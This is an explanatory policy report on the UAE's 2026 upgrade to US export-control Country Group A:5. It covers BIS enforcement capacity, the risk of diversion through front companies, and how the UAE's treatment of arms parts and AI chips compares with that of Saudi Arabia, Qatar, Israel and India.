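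The approved list guards against the most common kind of fraud. The front company in the example could no longer get a controlled camera under STA by inventing a survey firm, because the firm would have to be on a public list. It would have to pretend to be buying for a ministry instead. An exporter of military items would have another chance to catch the fraud, because every party to the sale must have appeared on an earlier US approval. Thermal cameras have no such requirement, and the ministry does not sign a statement, so a careful exporter should contact the ministry directly before shipping.

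Part 744 is less effective when a buyer lies convincingly. Apart from the Entity List and similar lists, many of its restrictions apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, of a prohibited end use or end user. An exporter can search public lists and ask questions, but officials who review a license application can also consult classified intelligence. If the CIA suspected that a particular Emirati agency was passing equipment to Sudan, BIS could deny the next license for exports to that agency without telling anyone why. Under STA, the exporter might ship before the government knew about either party to the transaction.

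BIS could still act on such a warning by telling exporters that they need a license for that agency, or by changing the list. But an official would first have to connect the intelligence with a sale that nobody had submitted for review.

How much the loss of advance review matters depends on the recipient. The Emirati armed forces seem very unlikely to sell aircraft parts to Iran, which attacked their country in 2026. The American companies on the list have large businesses at home to protect. The loss matters most where Emirati policy differs from American policy, as it allegedly does in Sudan.

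### Who would notice?

The upgrade shifts work from reviewing sales to policing them, so preventing diversion depends heavily on BIS's enforcement staff. Export control officers like the one in the UAE visit buyers before a license decision and later check whether the goods are still where they should be. BIS did not say in July how many visits it makes in the UAE each year or whether it would increase them.

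The number of enforcement officials abroad is growing, but from a low base. The bureau had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026, 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas, according to Kessler, who asked Congress for enough money to have 65. The request would also raise the unit's total positions from 299 to 669 and its budget from $122 million to $301 million.

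Kessler told the House committee that the unit's officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The full request would little more than double its staff.

BIS has become tougher on the violations it does find. Its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In the year before the July hearing, it also announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, over illegal transshipment. Large fines give American exporters a strong reason to check their Emirati customers, but they do little to deter a front company in Dubai that has no assets in the United States and can close within days.

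BIS's main tool against such companies is the Entity List, but under Part 744 the list restricts sales to a company only if BIS has added it. In a letter of July 29 released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren wrote that BIS had made no additions since October 9, 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. She also cited a Reuters report that BIS had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks.

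The same letter contains some support for the upgrade. License applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, so a trusted buyer had good reason to want an alternative. But STA will not free many officials to concentrate on riskier sales, because BIS expects the July rule to save only about 50 applications a year, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 30,500 it handled in 2025.

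Meanwhile, BIS has more to police because the November chip rule requires it to monitor how data centers around the world use their computers, not only where the chips go. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than BIS.

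The affiliates rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has suspended until January 10, 2027, would make front companies harder to use. BIS introduced it in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) because of concerns about diversion. The rule covers companies at least half owned by listed firms. Sales to a trading company in a Dubai free zone that belonged to a blacklisted Chinese manufacturer would need the same licenses as sales to its parent, even if BIS had never heard of the subsidiary. While the suspension lasts, an American supplier may be able to sell to the subsidiary as it would to any other company in the free zone.

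## How does the UAE's standing compare with that of other Gulf states?

The UAE is the only Gulf state in Country Group A:5. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman are still in D:3 and D:4, the two groups the UAE left in July. But the UAE trails its neighbors on some other measures of standing in Washington. Saudi Arabia has White House approval to buy F-35 fighters, which the UAE has wanted for years, and Qatar has a written American promise to respond if another country attacks it.

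The table combines the country groups in BIS's current list with each state's defense ties to the United States.

| State | Country groups | US defense title | Main security arrangement | Publicly announced AI chip approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | A:5, B | Major Defense Partner since September 2024 | Framework agreement on military cooperation and defense trade, 2024 | G42, November 2025; no license needed for approved recipients since July 2026 |
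| Saudi Arabia | B, D:3, D:4 | Major Non-NATO Ally since January 2026 | Strategic Defense Agreement, November 2025 | Humain, November 2025 |
| Qatar | B, D:3, D:4 | Major Non-NATO Ally since 2022 | Executive order on Qatar's security, 2025 | None on this scale |
| Bahrain | B, D:3, D:4 | Major Non-NATO Ally since 2002 | Security and prosperity agreement, 2023 | None on this scale |
| Kuwait | B, D:3, D:4 | Major Non-NATO Ally since 2004 | Defense cooperation agreement, 1991 | None on this scale |
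| Oman | B, D:3, D:4 | None | Agreements on US use of bases and ports, 1980 and 2019 | None on this scale |

The last column is incomplete because the government generally keeps individual licenses confidential. Amazon, for example, has data centers in Bahrain.

A BIS table from November 2011 already lists Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia in Country Groups D:3 and D:4. Qatar and Saudi Arabia have since become Major Non-NATO Allies, but BIS has kept them in both groups.

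### What the neighbors still lack

The five neighbors have roughly the standing the UAE had on July 9, 2026. Exporters to them can use the three modest exceptions for Group B countries, but the Group D listings restrict several other exceptions.

For example, the Texas company can now use TMP to show its long-range drone in Abu Dhabi, but not at the World Defense Show in Riyadh, because Saudi Arabia is in D:4.

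The rule on ordinary goods for drone factories also still applies to the UAE's neighbors. An American supplier needs a license to send electric motors to a Saudi company if it knows the company will use them to build a drone with a range of 300 kilometers. An American engineer who takes a job on that project may need one too. Neither restriction now applies to the same work in the UAE, even at a company that BIS has not approved.

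The difference is smaller for oil companies. ADNOC should be able to buy a $2,000 titanium valve under the small-order exception, but Saudi Aramco can't, because Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:3.

Emirati police and state-owned telecom companies now seem to qualify for the exception for cyber tools, but most government buyers in the other five Gulf states still do not. Those excluded include the Saudi telecom company stc, in which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund holds a majority stake.

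American companies face the same divide when they build data centers. Leber and colleagues wrote in July that Iranian attacks had damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain and the UAE, and that its servers there had been offline since early March. If Amazon rebuilds with new AI chips, it can receive them in the UAE without a license because it is on the approved list. That list covers only the UAE, so Amazon would generally need a license for the same chips in Bahrain.

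### What the defense titles mean in law

Major Non-NATO Ally is a legal status that the president can grant under the Foreign Assistance Act after giving Congress 30 days' written notice. An ally with this status can host American war reserve stockpiles and borrow equipment for joint research. Its companies can also bid to repair American military equipment outside the United States.

The status also affects exports somewhat, mainly under the State Department's rules, the ITAR. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that the status would streamline some ITAR requirements for commercial sales, particularly for space activities. For example, the ITAR automatically require special safeguards, such as Pentagon monitoring, when a country that is neither in NATO nor a Major Non-NATO Ally launches an American satellite. Saudi Arabia now has an advantage over the UAE in this respect, though neither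 country yet launches satellites from its own soil.

The National's *What does it mean for Saudi Arabia to be declared a major* (2025) noted that the status carries no US security commitment, and quoted the State Department's description of it as "a powerful symbol" of a close relationship.

Major Defense Partner is a looser title, since no general law defines it or lists its benefits. Congress wrote India's title into a defense law in 2016. The Biden administration gave the UAE the title in September 2024, together with a framework agreement on military cooperation and defense trade. The title's value depends mostly on what the two governments agree to do with it.

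Neither defense title moves a country into A:5, and the UAE had held its title for 22 months before the upgrade. *Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (Federal Register, 2026) grants Saudi Arabia its title for the purposes of the Foreign Assistance Act and the Arms Export Control Act. BIS draws up its country groups under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act, and can choose whether to take a defense title into account.

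In practice, defense titles have usually had little bearing on which countries are in A:5. Washington Examiner's *What does it mean for Saudi Arabia to be a major non-NATO* listed the 19 countries that were major non-NATO allies before Saudi Arabia. Only five of them are in A:5: Argentina, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. All five belong to all four export control regimes, and that membership predicts A:5 placement much better than the defense title does. Pakistan has the same title as Japan but is in D:2, D:3 and D:4.

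### One helicopter part, two ministries

The Emirati and Saudi armed forces both fly American Apache attack helicopters. Suppose each defense ministry orders landing gear struts directly from the same American manufacturer. The State Department controls exports of the helicopter, but BIS controls exports of the struts as 600 series parts. Under the Country Chart, exporting the struts to either country requires a license.

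For the UAE, the manufacturer can use STA, following the same steps as for the F-16 doors.

The manufacturer cannot use STA for Saudi Arabia because the kingdom is not in any part of Group A, and the order is too large for LVS. RPL might cover a strut that replaces a broken one, but not ten to keep as spares. The manufacturer therefore has to apply for a license. Applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, and officials can attach conditions or refuse.

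US officials would probably approve a license for the landing gear, since the United States sold Saudi Arabia the helicopters and has little reason to withhold parts for them. A BIS license is also normally valid for four years and can cover repeated deliveries, so a second order might ship as quickly as one for the UAE.

Saudi Arabia can also avoid BIS by buying through the Pentagon, because the EAR do not cover Foreign Military Sales. In February 2026, the State Department approved a possible $3.0 billion sale of support for the kingdom's F-15 fighters. According to DSCA's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026), a notice from the Pentagon agency that manages such sales, the package includes spare parts, consumables and repairs. A:5 status makes little difference for parts that an air force can plan to buy years ahead, and helps most with unplanned orders placed directly with a manufacturer.

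The UAE's advantage over Saudi Arabia applies mostly to government buyers. The Emirati ministry can also get the $40,000 motor that turns a satellite's solar panels under STA, while the Saudi ministry needs a license. Private satellite companies in either country normally need a license, because BIS has not approved any Emirati space company.

### Saudi Arabia's agreements with Washington

Saudi Arabia got a large package eight months before the UAE's upgrade. When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement, and President Trump announced that the kingdom would become a Major Non-NATO Ally. He formally designated it on January 13, 2026.

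The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) lists the other parts of the deal. Trump approved a sale that included future F-35 deliveries. Saudi Arabia agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks and raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The two countries also signed memoranda or declarations on AI, critical minerals and nuclear energy.

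According to the White House's summary of the defense agreement, American defense companies will find it easier to operate in Saudi Arabia, the kingdom will help pay US costs, and it regards the United States as its main strategic partner. The summary does not mention any promise to defend Saudi Arabia. The Council on Foreign Relations (2025) added that the agreement expands the US military's access rights.

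The agreement did not change the kingdom's place in BIS's country groups either. Despite the promise to help American defense companies work there, the D:4 listing still restricts what those companies can supply to Saudi drone projects and what their American staff can do on them. BIS could remove that obstacle without changing STA.

Some of the reasons BIS gave for the UAE's upgrade apply to Saudi Arabia too. It has pledged a similar amount of investment and planned far larger arms purchases, which Arab News' *Trump designates Saudi Arabia as major non-NATO ally* put at nearly $142 billion. But Saudi Arabia was more cautious than the UAE in the Iran war, and BIS has not praised its export controls as it did the UAE's. CNN also reported in 2021 that Saudi Arabia was building its own ballistic missiles with Chinese help. The D:4 list exists for this kind of activity, though BIS may not have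 cited that report.

The UAE is ahead on nuclear power for now. It has had a cooperation agreement with the United States since 2009, while Saudi Arabia only finished negotiating its own in 2025. Trump signed a determination on the proposed Saudi agreement on July 16, 2026 (Office of the Federal Register, *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, 2026), six days after the UAE's upgrade. US law gives Congress time to review such agreements before they take effect.

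The Saudi terms also matter to the UAE because Washington promised it, in the 2009 agreement, terms no less favorable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If Saudi Arabia obtained the right to enrich uranium, the UAE could ask to renegotiate its own promise not to enrich. Neither the UAE nor its neighbors have such protection in export controls.

### The November 2025 chip approvals

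The United States treated the UAE and Saudi Arabia alike on AI chips until July 2026. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to monitor them.

That was enough to fill one 100-megawatt data center in each country, according to Leber and colleagues, and well short of what either company wanted. Humain had announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years, so the approval covered about 6 percent of that number.

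Saudi Arabia seems to have received its chips before the UAE did. Humain had at least some of them in December 2025, and G42's first shipment arrived in May 2026.

The July rule ended the equal treatment. G42 can now receive chips in the UAE without a license or a fixed limit, at least until April 2027. Humain needs a new license to receive more than its 35,000 chips, and officials can attach new conditions to each license. Supplement No. 8 has no Saudi section that Humain could apply to join.

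BIS confirmed the difference when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule restored the earlier license requirements for countries in D:4, which include all five of the UAE's Gulf neighbors.

The rule leaves Saudi Arabia worse off in one respect than some countries that BIS singled out as diversion risks. For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS exempted chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. It described no such exemption for countries in group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license but would generally need a license for one in Riyadh.

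It is uncertain whether Humain could use many more chips, and a license requirement hinders a company less if it isn't ready to order. Leber and colleagues wrote that Humain's executives gave few specifics about their building plans on a Saudi podcast in May and were mocked online for it. They also noted that, even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applying AI over training new models.

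### Where the neighbors are level or ahead

The F-35 is the clearest case. The UAE's attempt to buy the fighter stalled over US concerns about Huawei equipment in the Emirati mobile network. Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *‘Easier access’* (2026) did not expect A:5 status to change that, because the State Department controls the sale. Saudi Arabia, which is still in D:4, got the approval the UAE had been waiting for.

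The UAE has no comparable approval, although Saudi Arabia has not yet received any jets under its own. Breaking Defense's *F-35, tank sales part of new US-Saudi Strategic Defense Agreement* (2025) reported that the number of jets was unspecified. US officials said the Saudi version would lack some of the weapons and electronic warfare equipment on Israel's, according to Ynet's *US F-35s for Saudi Arabia to omit Israel’s advanced capabilities*.

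Qatar is ahead of the UAE on large armed drones. It agreed in May 2025 to buy the American MQ-9B for about $2 billion, while the UAE's purchase is still under discussion. C. Mark Brinkley, a spokesperson for the manufacturer, General Atomics, told Breaking Defense that the July rule would not affect those talks, though the company expected "much less red tape" in its other work with the UAE. Albert Vidal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought A:5 status could help later, if Washington approves the sale and General Atomics and the Abu Dhabi company Calidus then build the drones together in the UAE.

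Qatar also has the strongest security promise. About three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha in September 2025, Trump signed an executive order that treats any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to US peace and security and provides for a response that could include military force. A later president could revoke the order as easily as BIS could reverse the UAE's upgrade, but no other Gulf state has a comparable public promise from the United States. A weaker 2023 agreement commits the United States and Bahrain to meet immediately if Bahrain is attacked.

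The Secretary of State certified that an emergency required immediate arms transfers to Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, and waived the usual congressional review, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of Senate proceedings from May 12. All five countries were in D:3 and D:4 at the time, so those listings did not prevent the transfers.

The upgrade therefore did not put the UAE ahead of other Gulf states in everything they seek from the United States. A Gulf government that most wants fighter jets or a US promise to defend it has to deal with the White House, the State Department and Congress, and BIS's country groups have little effect on their decisions.

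### India's longer route

Emirati officials cited India when they asked for better treatment, according to The Jerusalem Post. India is the only other Major Defense Partner and is also in A:5, but it joined that group more slowly and on stronger grounds.

BIS removed India from D:2, D:3 and D:4 in January 2011. India then joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018, but was not admitted to the fourth export control regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. BIS moved India into A:5 in August 2018, seven and a half years after removing it from Group D. The UAE left Group D and entered A:5 on the same day, without joining any of the four regimes.

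India also got more than the UAE. Its entry in the table has no footnote and no approved list, so an American supplier can use STA to send the satellite motor to a private start-up in Bengaluru, if the start-up signs the statement and the sale meets the other conditions. The supplier needs a license to send the same motor to a start-up in Abu Dhabi. A state-owned Indian aircraft maker can likewise receive F-16 or Apache parts for a permitted military purpose, while a subsidiary of EDGE can't until BIS approves it.

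The Indian precedent therefore supports only part of the Emirati argument. It shows that BIS will give weight to a defense partnership, but not that a partnership can replace regime membership. BIS seems to have accepted this when it limited STA to named recipients in the UAE.

BIS could follow India's example and take a less ambitious approach with Saudi Arabia, removing it from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 first and leaving A:5 for later.

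### Israel is behind on parts and ahead on chips

News reports disagreed about Israel. Breaking Defense wrote that the UAE was the second Middle Eastern country in A:5, after Israel. Semafor wrote that no other state in the region, including Israel, had the same status. Semafor is right about Israel, which is in A:6 and also in D:2, D:3 and D:4. (Turkey is in A:5, for those who count it as part of the Middle East.)

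The difference between A:5 and A:6 is considerable for military goods. Israel, which is in A:6, also flies Apaches, but an American manufacturer can't use STA to send it the landing gear struts, because the A:6 version of the exception excludes the 600 series. That version also excludes spacecraft parts. In principle, the Emirati defense ministry can now buy both with less paperwork than Israel's can.

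For AI chips, however, Israel was better placed than the UAE. Under the enforcement policy described in the July Federal Register notice, Israel's place in A:6 exempted it from the chip license requirement for D:4 countries. An ordinary Israeli company could therefore buy the chips without a license, while an unlisted Emirati company could not. The earlier requirements that BIS restored in November had contained the same exemption for A:6, so Israel probably keeps its advantage.

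Israel has other privileges that no Gulf state shares. US law protects its "qualitative military edge", or superiority over its neighbors' forces, and the government must consider that edge when it notifies Congress of large arms sales in the region. Congress also normally gets only 15 days to review a large sale to Israel, compared with 30 for a Gulf state. These rules cover defense articles, so they don't give Israel a say over the BIS-controlled parts that the UAE receives under STA.

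BIS still has Israel in A:6, which is hard to explain if A:5 is simply a reward for helping against Iran, since Israel fought in the same war. A lack of support in Congress does not easily explain it either. In a 2014 law, Congress named Israel a "major strategic partner" and told the president to take steps to make it eligible for the fuller version of STA. Congress noted in the law that Israel had declared its adherence to three of the four regimes without being a member.

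### Will the others catch up?

Leber and colleagues predicted in July that a rule favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel was unlikely to "prove sustainable". They expected both countries and other Gulf states to seek a similar arrangement. If these states succeed, many more countries will have access to some of the most sensitive American exports.

There are good reasons to expect other Gulf states to request similar upgrades. Saudi Arabia can cite its defense agreement, its investment pledge and the UAE's upgrade, which came without membership in any multilateral export control regime. The UAE's successful use of India's example also shows that this White House accepts arguments from precedent. BIS could follow the UAE model with a Saudi approved list that names the defense ministry and Humain and leaves everyone else under the old rules.

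However, little has happened since July to support the prediction. BIS's country table shows no change for any of the other five Gulf states or Israel, and none of them appears to have publicly asked for A:5. They may have asked in private, as the UAE did for years.

The November chip rule points toward tighter controls. BIS restored license requirements for the UAE's neighbors and added one for Singapore, a close partner in Country Group A:6. If the administration were preparing to upgrade Saudi Arabia, it could have exempted the country in that rule.

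Israel's experience also suggests that unequal treatment may not end quickly. Israel has been one column short of A:5 for twelve years, despite an instruction from Congress in its favor. The prediction of a quick change is more convincing for Saudi Arabia, which has more money to offer and already has the US president's approval to buy F-35s.

Saudi Arabia's D:4 listing subjects its buyers to the chip license requirement, so removing the country from that list to help its drone industry would also let its ordinary companies buy top-end chips without a license. BIS faced the same problem with the UAE and kept the requirement by naming the country separately. The November rule offers a simpler solution. It lets the Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, add countries to the five that need a license because of diversion risk. The United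 States could then ease Saudi access to drone parts while keeping control of the chips, though the Saudi government might dislike being named a diversion risk.

The gap could also close if the UAE lost its upgrade. Leber and colleagues thought the upgrade might be vulnerable if relationships in the region shifted or Washington's leadership changed. BIS could put the UAE back in D:4 with a single rule, and the Democrats who take over Congress in January are more interested in reviewing the UAE's status than in extending it to Saudi Arabia.
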